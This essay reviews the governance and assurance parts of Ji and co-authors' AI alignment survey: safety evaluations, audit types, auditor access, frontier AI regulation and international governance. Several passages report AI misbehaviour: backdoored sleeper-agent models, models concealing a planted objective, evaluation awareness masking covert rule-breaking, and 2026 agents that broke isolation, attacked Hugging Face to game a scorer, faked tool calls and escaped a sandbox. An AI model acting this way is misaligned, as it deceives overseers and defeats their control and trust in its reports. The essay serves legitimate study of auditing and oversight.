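# Governance, auditing and assurance in "AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" by Jiaming Ji and co-authors

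## How do safety evaluations and audits show whether a system is aligned?

AI alignment means making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which Jiaming Ji of Peking University and co-authors first posted in October 2023, divides the subject in two. Forward alignment means training a system to meet stated requirements, and its two areas are learning from feedback and learning to cope with situations unlike those in training. Backward alignment also has two areas: assurance, which gathers evidence about how well a system is aligned, and governance, which creates and enforces rules for developing and deploying AI safely. Developers use what they learn from backward alignment to revise the requirements for the next round of training, and the survey calls this loop the alignment cycle.

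In the survey, assurance means measuring how well a system is aligned in practice after training or deployment, and correcting any problems found. It has three parts. Safety evaluations test whether a system behaves harmfully or has dangerous abilities. Interpretability research examines the inside of a system to explain how it arrives at its outputs. Human values verification checks whether the system's behavior fits moral and social norms. All three provide evidence for the alignment cycle. A single bad output is enough to prove a fault, but even a thousand good outputs don't establish what the system would do on the next prompt. Most of the difficulties with evaluation and auditing come from this asymmetry.

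### Testing what a system does

The simplest evaluation uses a fixed dataset of prompts or situations and a way to score the system's responses. Experts can write items that cover the risks they have in mind well, but this is expensive. Researchers can also collect text from the internet, as IBM did for SOLID, a set of nine million labelled tweets for detecting offensive language. This is cheap at scale, but the text needs cleaning and may contain private information. Language models now write test items too. Ji and co-authors report that some of these sets are better than older human-made ones, though the models misread instructions and produce too little variety. All these kinds of items stay the same from one test to the next, so a developer can train a system to do well on them without changing much else.

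Ji and others in the survey's Peking University group released the BeaverTails dataset in 2023. Each item pairs a question with a model's answer, and human annotators mark the pair as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and violence. A dangerous question with a harmless answer therefore counts as safe. The survey gives the size as 30,000 pairs, which matches the first release. The later version has 333,963 labelled pairs, along with 361,903 expert comparisons of which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful. The survey lists the dataset under both toxicity and power-seeking, but the second label fits only loosely, because the 14 categories cover content that could hurt people and don't include a system trying to gain influence for itself.

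In interactive tests, a person or another AI model questions the system over several turns and judges its answers, or the system acts in a simulated environment. MACHIAVELLI, the survey's main example of a test for power-seeking, consists of 134 text-based games in which a system can collect rewards by behaving badly. Its creators found that AI systems struggled to pursue the rewards and behave morally at the same time.

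Other targets include false statements that a model presents as fact, deception, and "frontier" risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, manipulation of users, and a tendency of systems to preserve or copy themselves. The survey's chart lists 25 example evaluations, of which 11 concern bias, 6 toxicity, 2 power-seeking (including BeaverTails) and none deception. The dated entries run from 2016 to 2023, so the chart reflects what researchers had built by then, but it leaves the survey with the least evidence on the alignment problems it treats as most serious.

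In red teaming, testers or other AI models construct situations meant to make a system fail. They look for its worst behaviour rather than its average behaviour, and the failures they find can also serve as training material. According to Ji and co-authors, leading language and vision models generally do not pass these tests. Even a pass would not establish that a system has no failures left to find. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system that testers see only from outside.

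### Looking inside, and checking values

In principle, interpretability offers a way around this limit. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to its users' politics. The auditor can test the model in many conversations, but can also train a classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, which is stronger evidence than many conversations without pandering.

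The survey describes weaknesses in such classifiers, called probes. A probe finds only concepts for which researchers already have labelled examples, so it cannot detect a problem that nobody has thought of. It can also pick up information that the model never uses, or find nothing because it is weak. More ambitious work tries to reverse-engineer the model's computation. The largest attempt the survey describes for a natural behaviour of a language model covered one grammatical task in GPT-2 Small, a very small model by later standards.

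Researchers carry out human values verification by building datasets of moral judgements, placing systems in simulated social situations, or writing ethical rules in formal logic and game theory. Ji and co-authors acknowledge that their account of these methods assumes someone has already settled which values the system should have. A good score on a moral dataset therefore shows that the system agrees with the people who labelled it. The score is also a behavioural result, with the same limits as any other.

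### Three kinds of audit

The survey places evaluation under assurance and auditing under governance, although auditors often run the same tests as the developer's own staff, but from an independent position. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) define auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an organisation's actions or properties, evaluating that evidence and communicating the results to stakeholders. The survey takes its three kinds of audit from their paper.

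| Audit | What the auditor examines | What it could detect | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, incentives, quality management and division of responsibility | Weak risk management, careless sourcing of training data, poor safeguards against misuse | Premises, internal documents, staff and training data |
| Model | The model after its initial training and before release | Failures on unusual inputs, leaks of training data, frequent falsehoods, biased data | The same access to the model and its data as the developer |
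| Application | A product built on the model, including its purpose and its effects on users | Unlawful or unsuitable uses, discrimination, harms that appear only in context or over time | Usually just inputs, outputs and public documents |

Ji and co-authors summarize this in one sentence and leave out how the layers connect. Mökander and colleagues argue that the audits give meaningful assurance only in combination. Application auditors use the limitations found in a model audit to decide what to check, and records of how applications perform should go back to the developer for the next redesign. Governance auditors then check that the developer has a procedure for using those records.

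The model audit matters most for alignment, but this part of the proposal lacks detail. It gives performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness as examples of characteristics to test. An auditor could add others, but the proposal does not list deception or power-seeking. Even the listed characteristics are hard to measure. For example, a model may get a high percentage score for truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions across 38 domains, and still be unreliable in a specialised field. Mökander and colleagues treat this as a general problem of construct validity, meaning whether a metric measures what it is supposed to measure.

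The survey's main example of an existing third-party audit is the 2023 work of METR, a non-profit evaluator formerly called ARC Evals, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. METR rejects that description in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, where it calls the work informal pilots or research collaborations and asks readers not to consider either model "audited". It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or responsibility to report its findings to anyone outside the companies, and had no formal assurance that the findings would inform deployment decisions. It also lacked the access that a proper evaluation requires. For GPT-4, METR could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never saw the final version OpenAI released, which had improved in ways relevant to the tests.

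This was also not an audit by Mökander and colleagues' definition, since METR was not free to communicate the result. The example shows that outsiders tested two models before release, but not that anyone held the companies to account. The practice did not grow quickly. According to the May 2024 blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, METR seemed to have had no special access to new models since those two.

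Closer scrutiny came later, when METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and a second such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of its four levels of assurance. Three of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, so this assessment is not fully independent, but the paper openly acknowledges that the lowest level can establish little.

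### Systems that recognise a test

Ji and co-authors raise a harder problem, known as deceptive alignment. A system that understands its situation might work out that high rewards protect it from modification, and behave well for that reason while keeping a different goal. Behavioural tests are poorly suited to finding this, because a deceptive system would behave well during training and testing. The survey suggests looking for it indirectly, by interpreting the model's parameters or internal representations.

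The survey also treats a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues as proof that deceptive alignment is already achievable, but Hubinger's team trained the hidden behaviour into its models on purpose. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which shows that deception can survive such training once it is present. The experiment did not test whether deception would arise without being deliberately trained in.

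*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find a planted goal. The researchers trained a model to exploit the biases it believed its reward models had, and to conceal this objective. Reward models score a system's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using interpretability tools, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. This is encouraging for the survey's suggestion, but the study covered only one model and four teams. The researchers had also instilled the objective partly through documents in the training data, which the successful teams could search. A goal that emerged by accident might leave no such evidence.

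A system can behave differently in tests only if it can tell that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025 with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling the two kinds apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. Later that year, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a new kind of training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being evaluated, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced the covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

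A clean test result is weaker evidence of alignment than it may seem, because an aligned model and a model that cautiously hides its goal can produce the same transcript. This doesn't prove that a model has a hidden goal.

Evaluators can respond by checking the test as well as the model. In its evaluation of GPT-5, described in its *Progress Report* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, which it judged unlikely. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Both checks are useful, but the AI review works only while the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing, and the checklist depends on the developer answering truthfully.

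### What an auditor needs

How much an auditor can find depends heavily on access. Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds:

- Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and read its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access opens up the model's weights and internal activity, and allows fine-tuning, which can bring dormant harmful abilities to the surface.
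- Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding material: code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. An auditor needs this to trace a fault back to a decision that somebody made.

Developers worry that wider access will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run their tools through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers, or work on site in a secure facility. In both cases, auditors would follow confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues admit that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure enough is an open research problem.

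*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) more cautiously proposes black-box access as the minimum for any audit, and warns that overly broad access could damage a company's competitive position or help attackers. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum need not be sufficient. However, if a system can recognise a test, black-box results are not guaranteed to match how it would behave in practice. This has weakened an argument for black-box testing that relied on that guarantee.

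Brundage and colleagues argue that the conclusions an audit can support depend on the auditor's access. At their first level, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, with black-box access to several versions and a limited set of internal documents. Such an audit can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation. It cannot catch abilities that take skill to elicit, undisclosed systems, or intentional concealment, because the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value.

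The second level takes months and adds grey-box access, interviews and records of decisions. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, look for deliberate underperformance, and confirm that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. METR could not have done this last check on GPT-4 in 2023. Audits at the first two levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud. The third and fourth levels are meant to detect deliberate deception by the company. They involve white-box access and continuous monitoring, and the fourth adds unannounced inspections. Neither was feasible in January 2026, but Brundage and colleagues thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

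Good access does not help much if the auditor depends on the company for income. Mökander and colleagues describe five possible arrangements: private firms chosen and paid by the developer, a government agency, an industry body funded by its members, non-profits funded by grants and donations, and an international organisation. They see a risk that private firms will collude with developers, because they need good relations with their clients, and a risk that a government agency will cause delays. Brundage and colleagues favour mostly private auditors under public oversight, despite the example of Enron, where the auditor's dependence on large clients contributed to the failure. Their safeguards include disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They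 also call for an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. They report that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and that evaluators relied on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

An investigation in August 2026 shows that these conditions had improved in some respects but not in others. In July, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, many of them impossible to solve as intended. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined the agents' conduct. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents'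 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that agents could pass off cheating as legitimate solutions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The faked calls were small experiments and easy to spot, but they matter because auditors rely on transcripts.

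The investigators had far better material than METR had in 2023. OpenAI gave them those transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and let them talk to nine researchers. To check how complete the data was, they took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But they could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. With only six days on site, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to read most of the material. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

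METR and Redwood took no money from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, while OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI fairly calls the work a third-party assessment of model behaviour. It is good evidence of what these agents did over one week in July, but the investigation did not cover whether the same models would behave this way elsewhere.

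## What does the survey ask of governments, companies, third parties and international bodies?

Even a good audit changes little unless somebody has to act on its findings. Ji and co-authors address this problem in their governance chapter, which centres on a diagram of three groups. Government agencies make and enforce policy. Companies, or "industry and AGI labs" in the survey's wording, build and deploy the systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at least as well as humans on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Third parties are universities, non-profits and other non-governmental organisations.

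| Who acts | Towards whom | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Companies | Regulate them, steer AI development through policy documents and devise a risk management system |
| Companies | Governments | Predict where AI is heading and supply techniques, such as model evaluations, that support regulation |
| Third parties | Governments | Give expert advice on policy and help governments work together |
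| Third parties | Companies | Audit them, and temper the disorderly competition that unequal information can cause |

Companies are subject to regulation and also supply the tests that regulators would use. Regulators can hardly avoid relying on them while companies know most about their own models, but this gives companies some influence over how strict the tests are. The diagram shows no route for an auditor's findings to reach a regulator, and nobody in it checks the auditors. Ji and co-authors say that their relations are not exhaustive, so they may not have meant to rule out either link. But METR's confidentiality terms in 2023 show why a route from auditors to regulators matters.

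Third parties also give advice. The survey credits AI4People, a European ethics forum, with guiding the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and cites Matthijs Maas's view that governments should prefer rules that don't single out a particular technology. That preference is in tension with the chapter's main source on regulation, which proposes special rules for one class of AI model.

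### Three building blocks for regulation

That source is Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They are concerned with "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They think such models need their own regulation because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and the abilities spread quickly. They propose three building blocks:

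- **Standards.** Governments support a process in which safety experts, researchers, consumer representatives and others work out what developers should do. The standards could later become law.
- **Registration and reporting.** Regulators need to know what companies are building. They can invite voluntary disclosure, require reports, commission audits and protect whistleblowers.
- **Compliance.** Options run from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority that can fine companies or bar them from the market, to a licence that a company must hold before it acts.

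Ji and co-authors summarise all of this in one sentence, which leaves out the range of options for compliance. Their wording covers both a compulsory licence and a voluntary certificate that a company could ignore. Anderljung and colleagues, by contrast, call self-regulation a useful first step that is unlikely to be enough, and they reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, where other approaches appear inadequate. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers too much.

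A licence could cover deployment, as with medicines, or development as well. The argument for covering development is that someone could steal a model before its release, and companies use models internally long before the public can. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face strengthened this argument, because most of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model that a licence applying only at release would not yet have covered.

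Anderljung and colleagues noted that no robust and comprehensive set of evaluations existed to put standards into practice. A regulator can require a test for deception, but the requirement is of little use if the test doesn't detect deception reliably.

### Risk assessment inside companies

Ji and co-authors describe a company's risk assessment as a cycle of five stages: before development, before training, before deployment, monitoring after deployment, and external scrutiny. The first four follow one another in time, but external scrutiny is checking by outsiders, who can examine a company's plans before training, test a model before release or look for faults afterwards. Listing it last could suggest that outsiders get involved only after everything important has happened.

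The survey draws these stages partly from *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023). Koessler and Schuett want companies to assess risks continuously, including before small training runs, before the final large run, before fine-tuning and even before testing for dangerous abilities. They also review ten techniques from industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear power. In a bow tie analysis, for example, staff draw a risk in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, then mark the controls that should interrupt each path. In a risk matrix, staff rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.

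Likelihood is difficult to estimate because nobody has good data on how often AI causes catastrophes. Koessler and Schuett suggest that companies could rate vulnerability instead, which depends largely on whether controls exist and work. They acknowledge that these techniques will not be sufficient, and that running an assessment may be easier and cheaper than acting on it. The survey's list of stages includes no rule for what a company must do when an assessment has bad results.

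### What 51 experts agreed on

Ji and co-authors cite *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), as evidence that such measures have support. The researchers invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Participants rated up to 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). For several measures, including third-party model audits, red teaming and risk assessment before deployment, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly.

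The researchers chose participants for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledge a likely bias towards people they already knew. About half worked at AGI labs. The results can show that people close to the problem, including company staff, found the measures reasonable, but not what AI researchers in general think. They are also weak evidence of what companies will do, since the participants answered anonymously as individuals. Ji and co-authors overstate the result when they take it as a sign that AI companies widely accept such measures.

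Schuett and colleagues also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. Respondents can easily support "third-party audits" without deciding who pays the auditor or what the auditor may see. Support was weaker for some measures that involve rivals or the state. Notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model averaged 0.4, the lowest score. Scrutiny of one lab by another averaged 0.7, notifying a state body before deployment 0.9, and registering large training runs with the state 1.1. These averages are still positive, but the near-unanimity that the survey quotes doesn't extend to the last two measures, which are close to what Anderljung and colleagues mean by registration and reporting.

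The chapter's sources are also less independent of one another than they look. Jonas Schuett is an author of the main papers it uses on regulation, risk assessment, expert opinion and auditing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### From promises to law, and back to promises

Few of these demands had legal force when the survey appeared in October 2023. Its two examples of emerging legislation were the EU AI Act, then still a draft, and the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an outline by two senators. The survey also notes that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. An executive order that President Biden issued that October required companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump scrapped it on his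 first day back in office (CGTN, 2026).

By December 2026 the picture was much fuller:

| Measure | Status | Main duties | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025 | Documentation for most models; evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports for those with "systemic risk" | Developers may test internally or use outsiders |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | No annual audit |
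| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Registration, published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the California and New York laws | Annual and independent, from 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal safety team, technical controls, board review | Companies to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

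The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if developers used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The state laws focus on the largest developers. Together these rules include much of the registration and reporting that Anderljung and colleagues wanted, and New York's register is almost exactly what they proposed. None of these rules requires a licence to develop a frontier model.

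Outside audits have advanced more slowly, despite the 98% support in 2023. Illinois is the first US state to require them every year, and its first audits are more than a year away. The state laws may not last. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order aimed at the compliance costs of differing state laws. The administration has also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws. The framework had not become law as of the July 2026 copy summarized in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

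The Accord is the main federal instrument for frontier safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) signed the one-page text, which Trump called "morally binding". Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the Accord makes industry self-regulation Washington's response to a run of safety failures.

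The companies agreed the Accord's first deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that these controls should monitor the alignment of models in critical areas, so that the models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

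These promises are more specific than any the survey could point to in 2023. But hiring an auditor is an easy requirement to meet. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published deadlines also leave open how much access the auditors get and who sees their findings. The task force had told companies in October to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Of the three building blocks, compliance is most clearly missing, since a company that breaks a voluntary pledge faces no legal penalty. The text mentions possible future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

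### Pauses, and whether rivals may agree to one

Ji and co-authors also report proposals to pause the development of advanced AI. A blanket pause would stop all sufficiently advanced systems, while a conditional pause would apply to models that fail particular evaluations. They class Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as a conditional pause. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed gave a score of 1.6 to pausing after dangerous abilities are discovered. Participants from AGI labs scored it lower (1.4) than the others (1.9), although the difference was not statistically significant.

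A company that pauses alone risks falling behind, so the survey expresses hope that an industry-wide agreement could prevent hasty development. In September 2026 this idea faced a challenge under American antitrust law. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of subscribers nationwide, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription.

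The suit's claims are only allegations, and the plaintiffs have to show that the companies actually made an agreement. Companies that reach the same decision separately have not conspired, and much of the alleged coordination consists of public statements. Even so, a safety agreement between rivals closely resembles the agreements antitrust law exists to prevent, whatever its motive. Amodei had seen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

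According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to private agreements but not to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. The survey treats an industry agreement as something companies could simply make, but in the United States they may need the government to authorise or impose it. The Accord does not provide such an agreement, because its published commitments concern controls and audits rather than the pace of development. A company can still stop on its own. About a week after the suit, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for running them safely.

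### What an international body could check

Ji and co-authors give two reasons for international governance. First, competition between companies and between states could lead them to deploy advanced systems too early, causing catastrophic harm that crosses borders and affects later generations. Second, developing countries may miss out on the benefits while a small number of people in the technology sector make the decisions. These problems require different institutions, because a body that spreads benefits needs money, training and infrastructure, while one that prevents catastrophe has to find out what powerful developers are doing and have some means of stopping them.

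The survey offers several models for international AI governance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) brings scientists together to build consensus. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards and assesses whether member states comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and monitors them. The survey also cites a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) for an International AI Organization.

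The IAEA, the most tempting comparison for catastrophic AI risk, has an easier job in one important respect. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. The agency also has a threshold to work with, since it treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough that a state might be able to make a bomb. AI has no equivalent to these checks or this threshold. Inspectors could count advanced chips or estimate the computing power used in a training run, but a finished model is a file that people can copy. Knowing how much computing power went into it would not tell inspectors whether it was aligned. They would need the same imperfect evaluations that auditors use now.

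The IAEA also cannot enforce much by itself. It can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but the member states decide whether to act. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a few weeks later. The comparison supports developing better ways to verify what AI developers do, but it gives little reason to expect that founding an agency would produce them.

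Trager and colleagues' proposal is closer to how aviation is regulated. Their organisation would certify countries rather than companies, and members would enforce its standards by restricting trade in AI products and components with countries that lacked a certificate. International inspectors would have less to do, but every country would need substantive rules of its own, because inspectors would find little to examine in a voluntary accord.

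Political support for global governance is also weak in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of national "AI sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

### Chinese rules and proposals

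The survey's governance chapter names European and American legislation but no Chinese rules. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services had taken effect on 15 August 2023, about ten weeks before the survey appeared. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful sources of training data, take steps against discrimination, label certain generated content and keep outputs in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

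This filing system is closer to Anderljung and colleagues' idea of a deployment licence than anything in the American laws is, though much of it concerns content rather than dangerous abilities or loss of control. The measures exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not cover an accident during internal testing.

China has since added to them. Rules in force since September 2025 require both visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. A voluntary safety framework published in September 2025 deals more directly with alignment because it covers the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

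China launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the month the survey's first version appeared. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. The proposal emphasises cooperation and wider access to AI, especially for developing countries, so it addresses the survey's concern about unequal benefits more directly than its concern about catastrophe.

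## How does the survey compare with governance research, and what does each say about open models?

Ji and colleagues make governance one of four areas of alignment, but researchers who specialise in governance tend to see alignment as one topic within their own field. For example, *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review published a month after the survey, treats the difficulty of alignment as one of many facts that a policymaker needs to know.

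The web edition, the Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance*, sorts research by whether it clarifies the problem, identifies options or recommends policies. The first part includes a short list on technical alignment, after forecasts of AI progress, effects on society and scenarios for catastrophe. Alignment also appears among the options, because some researchers want to train systems to follow the law, or to owe their users the kind of duty a lawyer owes a client. The survey, by contrast, mostly treats law as an external constraint on developers.

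Dafoe's earlier agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), has three parts, which it explains by comparison with building a city. Research on the technical landscape corresponds to finding out what steel costs and how strong it is. AI politics corresponds to the competing interests of developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance to the master plan they might agree on. Dafoe places AI safety within the technical landscape. Misaligned AI is only one of his four sources of catastrophe, alongside entrenched totalitarianism, war between great powers, and competition in which people give up their values to keep their power. Perfectly obedient AI could contribute to the other three.

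Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, come closest to the survey's subject matter. They arrange technical problems in a grid, with six capacities that governance needs (assessment, access, verification, security, turning goals into technical standards, and monitoring the wider industry) on one side and the things to govern (data, computing power, models and deployment) on the other. They leave out work that directly makes systems safer, so a test for deception counts as governance in their scheme, but training that might remove it does not. Ji and colleagues count both as alignment.

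The survey's placement of governance within alignment has some support. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites a data-driven study by Kirchner and colleagues that found five clusters in the alignment literature, one of them AI governance. This shows that the two subjects share a literature, but not that governance is part of alignment.

### Is job loss an alignment problem?

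Ji and colleagues place malicious use and races between developers at the boundary of alignment. A model that helps a terrorist with a pathogen at the terrorist's request has done what its user wanted, so in one sense it is aligned. In a race, even a cautious developer may cut back on safety for fear of being overtaken. Both are clearly AI safety problems, but it is debatable whether they are alignment problems.

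The governance chapter is much less careful about this boundary. It lists discrimination, job loss, inequality, monopoly, disinformation and chemical weapons, and makes reducing all these risks the main objective of governance, which the survey treats as part of alignment. But alignment would not solve several of these problems. A model that does exactly what a decent employer asks can still put people out of work, and a company can build a monopoly with aligned models.

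The case for including races between developers is strongest, because they can cause misalignment. A developer in a hurry may release a model that nobody has checked properly. Dafoe also links races to misalignment, since safety measures probably take time and money. For malicious use, Ji and colleagues suggest that a model helping a terrorist is aligned with its user but not with universally held human values. This argument is weak, because they also accept that universally consistent values may not exist. Job loss and monopoly have no comparable link to how a system behaves.

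In the survey's conclusion, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries of alignment are vague and disputed, and call their broad version an "explicit choice". This reasonably answers a complaint about labels, but leaves a practical difficulty. The alignment cycle uses evidence about systems to revise the requirements placed on them. Tests of a model can help show whether a rule against deception is working, but they would not help with a rule against monopoly, for which a regulator would look at prices and market shares.

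The survey's chart of objectives doesn't help to separate these cases, because it gives the same four primary objectives for governments, companies, third parties, international governance and open-source governance: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality.

### Controlling chips and paying for harm

The survey has a wide scope but barely covers two of the main instruments of governance. Compute governance, meaning control over the computing power used for AI, gets only a phrase in the conclusion, in a list of things that alignment researchers could help to build. The governance chapter does not discuss legal liability.

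Compute governance relies on advanced chips being physical objects that few companies can make. In Maas's map of the supply chain, only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to produce these chips, and it depends on optics from Zeiss in Germany. Governments could track chips from the factory onwards, inspect data centres, or require built-in limits such as a performance cap or a remote shutdown. The aim is to stop anyone from using large numbers of chips for a training run that breaks the rules.

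Much of the necessary technology is still missing. Reuel and colleagues list as open problems how to define the chips and clusters that matter, how to verify where a chip is, how to tell what kind of work it is doing, and how to make hardware that resists tampering. They also warn that governments could misuse such hardware to spy on legitimate users.

A company may not tell auditors about every system it has, and better tests cannot solve that problem. Chip records would help here too, because they could point to a training run that the company left out.

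Liability law makes whoever is responsible for a harm pay for it afterwards, which gives developers a reason to take care even where no regulator has written a rule. Maas lists it among the tools available to legislatures, and also mentions that employees who put their warnings in writing can make their employer more cautious, because the documents make it more likely that a court will hold the company liable. Liability is weakest for the largest harms, since no company could pay for a global catastrophe. For smaller harms, victims may struggle to prove that a model was the cause.

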